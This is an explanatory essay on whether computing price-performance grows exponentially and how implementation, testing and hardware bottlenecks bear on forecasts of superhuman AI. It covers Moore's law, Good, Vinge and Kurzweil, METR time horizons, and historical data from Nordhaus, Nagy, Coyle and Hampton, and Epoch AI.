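# Is computing progress exponential, and do testing and implementation limit how soon machines surpass human intelligence?

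## What is the dispute about?

Forecasts of when machines will surpass human intelligence often start from the fact that computers have become faster and cheaper at a fairly steady rate for many decades. Some forecasters extrapolate this trend to predict when we will have superhuman machine intelligence, meaning an AI system that outperforms the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Others accept the trend but doubt the extrapolation, because they think the date depends on how long it takes to build, run, test, fix and deploy such a system.

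Those who expect machines to surpass human intelligence soon argue that computing progress speeds itself up. Better computers and software help engineers produce the next generation of both, so each step takes less time than the one before. The trend has continued even as several of the technologies behind it were replaced, so they consider it a better guide than a list of today's obstacles. They also argue that once machines do the research, human thought, the slowest part of the process, will no longer delay it. Those who expect a later date argue that some steps cannot be hurried. Training runs, experiments, safety tests and chip factories do not speed up just because the designers think faster. As thinking gets faster, these steps take up a growing share of the remaining development time, so further gains in thinking speed save less and less of it.

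### Four kinds of growth

People use "exponential" loosely for anything fast, and the looseness does harm here. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the doubling time (the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate) stays the same. In superexponential growth the doubling time shrinks as time passes. S-shaped growth starts out almost exactly like exponential growth and then flattens towards a ceiling; its standard form is the logistic curve. Here are the four, each starting at 1:

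| Period | Linear (adds 1) | Exponential (doubles) | Superexponential (multiplies by 2, then 2.1, then 2.2 ...) | S-shaped (logistic, ceiling 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 21 | 14 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 51 | 24 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 128 | 39 |
| 7 | 8 | 128 | 332 | 56 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 895 | 72 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 | 2,506 | 84 |
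| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 7,268 | 91 |

After one period, all four columns are at about 2. An observer whose measurements might be 20% too high or too low could not tell the last three columns apart until the fourth period. By the tenth period, they differ by a factor of 80.

Any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a short enough stretch. According to the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, this is why even sophisticated commentators project the current pace forward and underestimate future progress. A logistic curve, in turn, looks exponential at first. Its growth rate is the exponential rate multiplied by (1 − *x*/*K*), where *x* is the present size and *K* the ceiling. When *x* is 2% of *K*, the growth rate is only 2% below the exponential rate, which is hard to notice. When *x* reaches half of *K*, the growth rate is half the exponential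 rate, and the curve is at its inflection point, after which the yearly gains start to shrink.

Researchers disagree about whether AI progress is exponential even when they use the same measurements. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's figures for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025, and fitted an S-curve instead. They put the inflection point, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025, which had already passed. Their curve fitted the data more closely than METR's, but the comparison is loose because METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon and an S-curve has one more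 adjustable number. They concede that the data alone cannot rule out either shape.

Later models fit that curve poorly. A logistic curve stops accelerating at half its ceiling, so one that stopped accelerating in June 2025 would have a ceiling of a few hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) added an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, around the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

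In a second model in the same paper, which is harder to dismiss, Ge and colleagues treat capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for "reasoning", the training that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps. They prove that a product of several S-curves, spaced out in time, grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each component levels off, and goes flat after the last. Kurzweil has a similar view, in which each technology delivers exponential growth until engineers exhaust it, and then another takes over. But he expects the next technology to arrive, while Ge and colleagues see no guarantee that it will.

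### How the argument grew

Moore's law began as a claim about manufacturing cost. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, made it in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more parts, but bigger circuits also fail more often in production. So at any given time, there is a number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest. That number was 50 in 1965. It had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975. He had drawn his trend line through five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short online history of the forecast.

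Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) estimated that the complexity of the most advanced chips had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. The remaining factor of 100 came from what he called circuit and device cleverness, mostly from wasting less of the chip's surface. He expected no more than another factor of four from that source, so he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, which was still exponential but half the former pace. The slowdown was not visible in the plotted curve, and he predicted it by examining the sources of growth separately.

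The Computer History Museum also calls the prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the industry adopted it as a target and pushed its engineers to meet it. So some of the steadiness of the progress comes from planning and effort, and would last only as long as they did.

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the half of the argument about intelligence, which neither of Moore's papers discusses. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, he added, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. According to *AI Risk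 & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early writing on the subject, Good had already described the idea in 1959.

Good thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he was wrong. That error does not refute his reasoning that such a machine could design a better one, but the reasoning does not establish how long the machine would need to get that design built and working.

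Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, joined the two halves. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, told a NASA symposium that, largely on the strength of the hardware trend, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the future stop working. (In mathematics a singularity is a place where a quantity becomes infinite, as the steepest kinds of superexponential growth do at a finite date. Kurzweil, who also uses the word, says explicitly that growth rates would stay finite.)

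People who extrapolate exponential growth in computing get much of their confidence from the fact that even a very large error in estimating how much computing a mind requires would shift their predicted date by only decades. Vinge reports that at a workshop in August 1992, a minority put the largest computers within three orders of magnitude of the human brain, while another minority thought the gap might be as wide as ten. These estimates differ by a factor of ten million. But three orders of magnitude are about ten doublings, and ten orders are about 33, so the predicted dates would be only 23 years apart if computing power doubled every year, or about 46 if it doubled every two years.

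Vinge's forecast holds only while hardware keeps improving exponentially, and he included the main objection to it as a caveat. If the larger estimate of the brain's computing power was right, he said, hardware progress might level off before machines matched the brain, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. He also expected the software to take "lots of false starts and experimentation", so that thinking machines would arrive only after hardware was much more powerful than the brain.

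Kurzweil made the extrapolation systematic in two books, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and in his 2001 essay. According to his law of accelerating returns, technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce the next. He claims that growth is superexponential, which is a stronger claim than Moore's. An entry on the forum LessWrong says he predicts the Singularity for 2045.

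Some sceptics, including the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, argued that computation could not produce a mind at all, which would make the question of pace irrelevant. Others accepted that machines could surpass human intelligence but disputed how soon. One of them, the writer Kevin Kelly, objected that thinking alone cannot replace experiments that take time to run.

### The implementation cycle

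An implementation cycle is one round of designing, building, running, testing and revising a system. To improve an AI model, for example, a researcher thinks of a change to how the model learns and writes the code for it. She tries it on small models first, after waiting for a share of the company's chips, and then waits for the runs to finish. Many ideas fail at this stage. The company combines the successful ones in one large training run, which can use thousands of chips for weeks or months, and then trains the model further on particular skills such as programming. Testers look for errors and dangerous abilities, engineers fix what they can, and the testers look again. After release, customers find faults that nobody at the company foresaw, and the fixes go into the plans for the next model.

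A faster thinker spends less time inventing, coding and reading results, but the chips don't run any faster, and a trial of how a model behaves over a month of use still takes a month. However, a better designer may need fewer rounds of testing, learn more from small runs, or try many variants at once. Both points are sound, but people disagree about how large each effect is.

The length of each cycle determines which of the growth curves appears. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of AI systems is twice as capable as the last. If every generation takes two years, capability grows exponentially. If each generation does the design work for the next and so halves the time it takes, the cycles last two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into four years, which is Good's explosion. Now suppose that every cycle includes six months of running and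 testing that cannot be shortened. Growth speeds up for a few generations and then settles into an exponential with a doubling time of six months. This bottleneck, a step that holds back the whole process however much the others improve, prevents the explosion, but capability would still quadruple every year.

### Three questions that people run together

The question of how fast computing improves is mainly about price-performance, the number of operations per second that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Historical records can largely settle it.

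The date of the first superhuman system depends on the price-performance of computing, but also on how much intelligence more computing yields and how long the research takes.

When will such a system change the world outside the laboratory? That depends on factories, regulators, clinical trials and buyers as well.

Vinge covers all three events in the opening lines of his paper, which predict the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era "shortly after". Each event needs its own evidence. In the failure Vinge imagines, the first happens without the second, leaving magnificent hardware with no mind running on it. A superhuman system could also stay in a laboratory for years while its first drug designs went through trials on human patients. Much of the misunderstanding in this dispute comes from people defending a date for one event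 with evidence about another.

In an essay first published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky divided the advocates into three schools. Kurzweil's school holds that change accelerates along smooth curves, so one can predict when future inventions will arrive. Vinge's holds that nobody can predict a world with smarter-than-human minds in it, and Good's holds that using intelligence to improve intelligence sets off a runaway increase. The mild forms of these views support one another, but the strong forms conflict. For example, extending Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts Good's view, because machine researchers would make progress faster than the human researchers who produced the earlier trend. The historical record can therefore help to date the arrival of such machines, but it is a poor guide to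 the pace of progress afterwards.

Those two periods have started to overlap. AI systems now write code and run experiments for the people who build their successors, so the feedback that Good imagined partly exists, with humans still doing the rest. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, divides the feedback into three loops, depending on whether AI improves AI software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delay, the time it takes to train a new model, and will probably be the first that AI systems run by themselves. The chip production loop has the longest, because it requires building factories. If the software loop is strong enough alone, progress could accelerate rapidly on existing chips. Otherwise, acceleration has to wait for better chips or for the factories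 that make them.

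## Why do some people expect computing to keep accelerating?

Kurzweil made the fullest case for continued acceleration, in his 2001 essay and his books of 2005 and 2024. His first premise, that each advance helps to produce the next, fits the way engineers design computers. People designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Kurzweil explained on the science website Edge that by the early 2000s, a designer chose some high-level parameters and a computer worked out twelve levels of intermediate design.

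As computers become more cost-effective, companies and governments spend more on improving them, which reinforces the acceleration. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, argues that this spending increases the growth rate itself. By his figures, price-performance doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years around 1950 and about once a year by 2004.

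He expects a new technology to take over when the old one reaches its limit because this has happened before. In Edge's *One Half an Argument* he lists five technologies that computing has used so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes through the 1950s until they could no longer make them smaller and keep the vacuum. By then, transistors already had a market in portable radios, so a replacement was available. He thinks this is typical because investors and researchers start looking for a way round a limit once they can see it.

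Kurzweil's evidence is a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers, going back to the machines that counted the 1890 US census. It shows how many calculations per second each one delivered for $1,000. He found that the points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line.

### What the equations assume

The essay turns the first two premises into a small mathematical model. Let *V* be the computing speed that a fixed sum buys, and *W* the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to *V*. Together these give

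dW/dt = aW

where *a* is a constant. Twice the knowledge gives computers twice as fast, which produce new knowledge twice as fast. The solution is ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling time of 0.69/*a*.

That result holds only if speed is strictly proportional to knowledge of how to build computers. If speed grew only with the square root of knowledge, engineers would have to know four times as much to make computers twice as fast, and *V* would grow in a straight line. If speed grew with the square of knowledge, *V* would become infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative, because the speedups from independent inventions, such as a better circuit and a better processor design, multiply. But nobody has a unit for that knowledge, so nobody can check which of the three cases is correct.

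To get acceleration, he adds spending on computing, *N*, which grows exponentially at its own rate *n*:

dW/dt = aNW, with N = e^(nt)

The growth rate is now *aN*, so it doubles whenever spending doubles. If computing power starts out doubling every three years and spending doubles every decade, the doubling time falls to 18 months after ten years and nine months after twenty. This is double-exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. (The formula printed in the essay is weaker. Its exponent grows only with the square of time, so the growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year. That looks like a slip in the algebra, since the assumptions do give a true double exponential.)

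The model fits Kurzweil's own data badly. The curve he fitted to the twentieth-century machines is

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

On this curve, the growth rate rises by a factor of 3.4 per century. In the model, the growth rate rises in proportion to spending, so spending on computing should have risen only 3.4-fold between 1900 and 2000. It rose far more than that, as computing grew from a few tabulating machines to one of the world's largest industries. Nearly all of the extra money failed to raise the growth rate, most likely because each improvement cost more than the last. Tuomi (2002), in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, quotes a 1979 paper in which Moore showed that the labour needed to design a chip was growing exponentially and estimated that design costs were doubling every two years.

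The model also turns knowledge into faster computers instantly, with no time for building or testing. Kurzweil himself puts chip generations about two years apart. If computing power depends on what engineers knew two years earlier, and spending stays at a given level, the equation gives these doubling times:

| Spending on computing | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a two-year delay |
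|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 12 months | 24 months |
| 4 times as much | 3 months | 12 months |
| 32 times as much | 11 days | 6 months |

Growth is still exponential at each level of spending, and it still speeds up as spending rises. But the delay removes most of the acceleration, and removes more as growth gets faster. The 12-month starting figure is only an illustration, but any other figure would show the same pattern.

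### From the curve to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil predicts when computers will match the human brain by estimating how many calculations the brain performs per second. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. On his fitted curve, $1,000 buys that much computing power around 2023, and the equivalent of ten billion brains, his figure for the whole human race, around 2049.

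His two famous dates depend on his own judgement as well as on this calculation. In 1999 he first published his forecast that a machine will pass the Turing test in 2029. In this test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. The date falls a few years after the hardware becomes affordable, and he judged the length of that gap himself. It leaves some time for the software, much of which he expected to come from scanning and copying the brain. He also chose the threshold for the Singularity. *The Singularity Is Near* sets it at 2045, the year in which, on his projections, the machine intelligence created annually would be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

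The brain estimate treats each signal at a connection as one simple calculation. Kurzweil defends this by saying that most of a neuron's complexity serves to keep it alive. Neuroscientists don't know how much of that complexity also does useful computing, so the figure could be wrong by orders of magnitude in either direction. As with the estimates Vinge reported, such an error would shift the hardware date only modestly. At a doubling time of 16 months, a thousandfold error moves it by about thirteen years. Kurzweil also assumed that computers after 2000 would do neural network calculations, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. He estimated that this assumption makes the date about six years earlier.

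A more serious weakness is that the target measures only hardware. Kurzweil himself says that enough hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence, and software could lag well behind.

By Kurzweil's own figures, the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown more slowly since 2005 than the curve he fitted in 2001 implies. Kurzweil (2024) reports in *The Singularity is Nearer* that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing at the time of writing as it did in 2005, after inflation, and concludes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". The 2001 curve implies a gain of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, roughly twenty times more than he reports. It also implies that the doubling time would fall to 11 months by 2023, but he now gives it as about 16 months, longer than the one year he gave in 2001 and 2004.

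His figures still show a mild acceleration over the longer run. He says a dollar buys 1.6 trillion times as much computing as it did in 1959. Combined with the 11,200-fold gain since 2005, this implies that computing per dollar doubled roughly every 20 months before 2005 and every 16 months afterwards. This estimate rests on three data points. The book describes the trend since 1939 as "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth.

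A twentyfold shortfall is a little over four doublings, or about six years of progress, so it only modestly delays the date when $1,000 buys one brain's worth of computing. Without acceleration, later dates are delayed more. Going from one brain to ten billion requires 33 doublings, which take 26 years on the accelerating curve but 44 years at a steady 16 months each. Even if the first milestone had arrived on time in 2023, the second would move from 2049 to about 2067. So the case for 2029 requires only steady exponential growth, while dates in the 2040s that depend on enormous amounts of computing also require acceleration.

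### Did chips follow Moore's law at all?

Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher who studies technology and innovation, disputes Moore's law, the best-known part of the evidence. He claims that it "never was valid" and that people made it look valid by changing the definition and choosing convenient data.

Part of Tuomi's case is that the date assigned to a chip can vary by years. Intel's 16-kilobit memory chips were available in 1976, but they belong around 1983 if chips are dated by when manufacturers shipped the most units, as a sign of lowest cost. With that much freedom in choosing dates, it is easy to get a straight line. Moore's own check in 1975 had a similar problem. His newest example was a memory device that stored 16,384 bits, but Tuomi points out that Moore calculated as though it had about 64,000 components. With 16,000 or 32,000 components instead, the hundredfold gain that Moore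 credited to clever design would shrink to about 25-fold or 50-fold.

Tuomi also tested the popular version of the law, in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,250 transistors. At that rate, the Pentium 4 of 2000 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than the 42 million it had. He found that the count on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, then about every 33, and then about every 54 in the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families.

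These figures refute the 18-month version and show that progress was uneven, but they are consistent with exponential growth over the long run. Transistor counts rose from 2,250 to 42 million in 29 years, which is about 14 doublings, or one every two years, the rate Moore forecast in 1975. That average somewhat overstates the progress in processors, because most of the Pentium 4's transistors were memory, which engineers can pack more tightly. Tuomi's numbers are evidence against Kurzweil's claim of acceleration, because growth in transistor counts slowed for much of the period.

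Kurzweil replied to Tuomi in 2003, but he had already given his best answer in the 2001 essay. He argued there that speed per dollar is the right measure, because transistor counts miss improvements in how designers use the transistors, such as starting one instruction before the previous one has finished. This is a fair answer, and it means that his case depends on long records of price-performance, which need proper statistical tests. Even a smooth chart of transistor counts is therefore weak support for his law.

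### Are five technologies enough for a law?

Five technologies give only four handovers from one to the next. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude way to forecast from so few cases, gives something that has happened four times out of four a five-in-six chance of happening again. By the same rule, the chance that the next four handovers all succeed is five in nine. These odds are reasonable grounds for expecting one more handover, but the pattern is far from a law. The calculation also assumes that nobody picked computing because it had kept improving.

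In *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, a LessWrong reviewer accuses Kurzweil of choosing examples that fit his argument and leaving out the many technologies that do not. Readers who commented on the review supplied some, including nuclear power, drug discovery and processor clock speed. One noted that the speed record for crewed aircraft dated from 1976. Another answered that satellites had replaced spy planes and that supersonic airliners had lost money. That answer helps explain why aircraft stopped getting faster, but it also shows that Kurzweil's argument depends on continued demand, because money flows to a technology only as long as buyers want more of what it offers. Buyers have wanted more computing for a very long time, but nothing in the equations guarantees that they always will.

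Even if another technology replaces the silicon chip, computing might not keep improving at the same pace. The economist Arnold Kling accepted that new technologies could follow the chip, but objected that Kurzweil gives no reason why they should improve at the old rate. In Kling's view, extending the trend across such a change means relying on past values of a series while the structure behind it is changing, which economists consider dangerous. Kurzweil's argument that limits attract research money explains why people would search hard for a successor, but it is little help in predicting how good that successor would be.

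The sixth technology has not arrived on schedule. In 2001, Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. In 2024, he still described the transistor's successors as something to come. Yet computing became 11,200 times cheaper in the meantime, mostly through better integrated circuits. This supports the trend but fits his explanation less well, because the fifth technology lasted longer than he thought it could.

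Kurzweil also makes the much broader claim that all technological change is accelerating and that its overall rate doubles about every decade. "Change" has no unit, so he measures it by the gaps between milestones: billions of years to the first cells, tens of millions for the Cambrian burst of new animal body plans, tens of thousands for fire and the wheel, and a few years for the World Wide Web. In 2005, he plotted fifteen lists of such milestones compiled by different people. The milestones fell close to a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales for both time and the gaps.

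A chart like that can come out straight even if nothing is accelerating. A historian who remembers recent events in more detail might list one milestone from a billion years ago, one from 100 million, one from 10 million, and so on. Each gap would then be a tenth of the one before, purely because of how the historian chose the milestones. A historian with the same habit in 1900 would have found change accelerating towards a peak in 1900. Using fifteen lists does not remove the bias if all their compilers share it.

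Some of Kurzweil's milestones came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who reached a different conclusion. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the milestones, found that the S-curve fit better, and concluded that the rate of change was near its peak. But his method works only if all the milestones are equally important, and whether the transistor matters as much as the first animals with backbones is a matter of judgment. The milestones are too subjective to show which curve is right, so they add little to the evidence from computing itself.

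### How have Kurzweil's forecasts turned out?

Kurzweil made many dated predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), so people can grade him. He was the first to do so, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). He counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The success rate is 86% if the first two groups count as correct.

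Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade the predictions instead. The predictions for 2009 split roughly evenly between right and wrong, which Armstrong, in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), considered pretty good for forecasts made ten years ahead. The wording of the predictions probably explains part of the gap between the two results. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil*, the post with the 2009 results, pointed out that a vague prediction looks true to a charitable grader and false to a strict one, and that the person who made the prediction is likely to be the most charitable grader.

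The predictions for 2019 did much worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the volunteers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Share of the 2019 predictions |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

These shares are a rough guide to his skill. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, volunteers were instructed to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was, so a bold success counted no more than an obvious one. Many of the failures also concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with lifelike three-dimensional images of the other person, or a widely available and fully convincing artificial sense of touch. One wrong idea about how quickly virtual reality would spread could make a whole group of predictions fail.

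The kinds of predictions Kurzweil got wrong are more informative than the number he got wrong. One of the volunteers thought that he had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change and had done much better on software. This is surprising because his method starts from hardware, and the number of calculations a dollar buys did grow exponentially. But the predictions he missed were about products that somebody had to design, manufacture and persuade people to wear, and the price of computing was only one of the things holding them back.

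Kurzweil's record on AI itself looks better. Since 1999, he has kept to 2029 as his date for a machine passing the Turing test, and he cites a 2018 survey in which experts put human-level machine intelligence around 2060. By May 2022, the forecasting site Metaculus had also moved to 2029, and its estimate later came as early as 2026 for a time. This shift towards his forecast doesn't prove him right. He attributes it to the progress of large language models, so it supports his date more than his theory of why computing accelerates.

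## Has computing in fact improved exponentially?

Since the Second World War, the price-performance of computing has grown roughly exponentially, although its doubling time has ranged from about one year to more than three. Over a longer span the growth was superexponential, mainly because calculating machines improved little before the war. Ordinary processors have improved more slowly since about 2005. Specialised AI chips still improve quickly, but most of the recent growth in AI computing has come from buying more of them.

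### From clerks to microprocessors

Kurzweil's chart covered 49 machines. The economist Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from early mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006. He measured computing power relative to a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. By 2006, computers were about two trillion times as fast as that person, and an inflation-adjusted dollar bought seven trillion times as much computing. Measured against wages, which rose faster than other prices, the gain was 73 trillion-fold. Nordhaus's abstract gives the range of gains as 1.7 trillion-fold to 76 trillion-fold.

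No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several into one index. He compared the early machines by how fast they added, those from the 1940s to the 1970s by a formula that also accounts for memory, and later ones by standard test programs. Errors could build up across these links, so a colleague checked the index by timing a 1.7-gigahertz Dell on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The Dell was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion in the index, so the index tracks arithmetic well. Nordhaus thinks it understates overall progress, because the early machines could not do most modern tasks at any price.

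Nearly all of the gain came after the war. A statistical test put the break in the trend at 1944, though neighbouring years fit almost as well. Before then, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a clerk, and the price of computing hardly fell. Nordhaus's estimates of the price decline in each period imply these doubling times:

| Period | Doubling time of price-performance |
|---|---|
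| Before 1945 | over a century (no clear trend) |
| 1945–55 | 18 months |
| 1955–65 | 20 months |
| 1965–75 | 23 months |
| 1975–85 | 39 months |
| 1985–95 | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 14 months |

Computing per dollar doubled about every 18 months on average over the 61 years from 1945. But the pace slowed for four decades, more than tripled, and then slowed a little. Nordhaus could not explain the long slowdown or date it precisely. A forecaster in 1985 who extended the average pace of the previous forty years to 2006 would have underestimated computing per dollar by a factor of about 650.

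Nordhaus's data support Kurzweil's view that fast progress did not depend on integrated circuits, since it began two decades before Moore's forecast. They also support his complaint that transistor counts miss part of the progress. From 1982 to 2001, computing power grew 18% a year faster than the 18-month version of Moore's law would predict. But Kurzweil's fitted curve implies a 6,000-fold gain in price-performance between 1900 and 1940, when Nordhaus found almost none.

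### Is the growth faster than exponential?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested this on six data series that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published in 2006. The series measure how much information a device stores, how fast a cable carries it and how fast a machine calculates, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of them go back to the nineteenth century. Each includes only devices that beat all earlier ones, so missing data on mediocre machines does not matter.

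Koh and Magee had fitted an exponential to each series, with a method that treated every data point as independent. In practice, a technology that is ahead of the trend one year is usually still ahead the next, so neighbouring points partly repeat the same information. Nagy and colleagues allowed for this and fitted a more flexible curve:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here *y* is performance, *t* is time, α sets the level, β sets the speed, and λ sets the shape of the curve. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. The doubling time lengthens if λ is positive and shrinks if it is negative, by 0.69 × |λ| years every year. If λ were −0.1, for example, the doubling time would shrink by about 25 days each year. In all six series, λ was negative by a statistically significant amount, which rules out simple exponential growth over the whole period.

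With a negative λ, the doubling time reaches zero at a finite date and performance becomes infinite. No machine can be infinitely fast, so if this curve is right, the trend must break before then. The estimated dates were too uncertain to be meaningful.

The flexible curve may not be the right one. Nagy and colleagues also tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at whatever date fitted best. They scored every curve on how closely it fitted the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. The pair of exponentials scored better than the flexible curve on five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than it on four. But the differences were too small to rank the curves, which nearly coincide over the years with data and diverge widely only when extended beyond them.

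For predicting when machines will surpass human intelligence, this ambiguity matters more than the rejection of the exponential. If the pair of exponentials is right, growth accelerated once and has had a constant doubling time since. On the other two curves, the doubling time is still shrinking. Nordhaus's post-war figures fit the pair of exponentials better, since their doubling times fluctuate around an average and don't steadily shorten. Nagy and colleagues distrust that curve because a trend that changed once could change again, and the curve can't be used to predict when.

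They also offer a possible explanation for the shape, which bears on the dispute about bottlenecks. Suppose an invention needs many separate advances and becomes possible only when the last of them arrives. Suppose also that the cost of a technology depends in a particular way on the probability that it has arrived by a given date. The same family of curves then follows, with λ negative, zero or positive depending on how the waiting times for the separate advances are distributed. So a process limited by its slowest part can still grow exponentially or faster. This result depends heavily on the cost assumption, though, and the six series provide no test of it.

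### Ordinary processors since 2004

Until about 2004, chip makers got two benefits from shrinking transistors. More of them fitted on a chip, and each one used less power, so a chip with twice as many transistors in the same area ran no hotter. Engineers call the second effect Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. It let chip makers raise the clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes per second, with each generation.

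Dennard scaling ended because engineers could not lower the voltage much further without current leaking through transistors that were supposed to be off. Clock speeds stalled soon afterwards. Manufacturers kept adding transistors and used them to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Extra cores speed up work that can be split into parts, but not tasks in which each step has to wait for the one before.

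Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. They matched the prices of central processors, the general-purpose chips in most computers, with results from four industry-standard tests. Two tests measure how quickly a machine finishes a single task and two measure how many tasks it completes in a given time, which gives credit for extra cores. They did a similar calculation for graphics processors. These chips, originally made for video games, do many simple calculations at once and so suit machine learning. Their results imply these doubling times for price-performance:

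| Period | Central processors | Graphics processors |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–05 | 19 months | no data |
| 2005–15 | 40 months | 25 months (from 2006) |
| 2015–22 | 21 years | 44 months |

The 21-year doubling time exaggerates the slowdown because it averages tests with opposite trends. Between 2015 and 2022, the cost of completing many whole-number tasks fell by about 11% a year, while the cost of quickly completing a single task with decimal numbers rose by about 15% a year. Without that last test, the average cost fell by about 9% a year, which is a doubling time of nearly eight years. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and the chip shortages of the pandemic may have pushed some prices up. To that extent, the slowdown reflects higher prices rather than slower technical progress. Most of the machines tested were high-end servers, so the figures are weak evidence about laptops or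 phones.

Even so, the slowdown is large on every reading. In Coyle and Hampton's figures for central processors, the pace of improvement had already halved after 2005, when Dennard scaling ended, although they date the slowdown to the mid-2010s and say it did not start earlier. Their measures of performance, which do not depend on prices, show a similar slowdown. Performance rose about a hundredfold between 2000 and 2022, whereas doubling every two years would have raised it 2,000-fold.

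The slowdown affected some uses of computers more than others. Progress almost stopped for people doing accounts, but it continued at a slower pace for people training neural networks. Coyle and Hampton had no data on how much work had moved to graphics processors, so they estimated the average cost of computing under several assumptions. If the graphics share grew to half of all computing by 2022, the average cost fell by about 17% a year after 2015, compared with 3% for central processors alone. If it grew to only 5%, the average cost fell by about 4% a year.

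### AI chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, has measured the price-performance of the chips that AI companies buy. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divided the total computing power of the AI chips sold by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. The computing power a dollar bought grew by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, which means it doubled every 1.7 years.

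Twelve quarters is a short period for identifying an exponential trend, and these twelve don't look much like one. Until mid-2024, price-performance grew by only 6% a year, while buyers mostly wanted the same chip, the H100 from Nvidia, the largest maker. It then roughly doubled in a year as they switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. The measured growth rate therefore depends heavily on the period chosen, with near stagnation before mid-2024 and growth at twice the average rate afterward.

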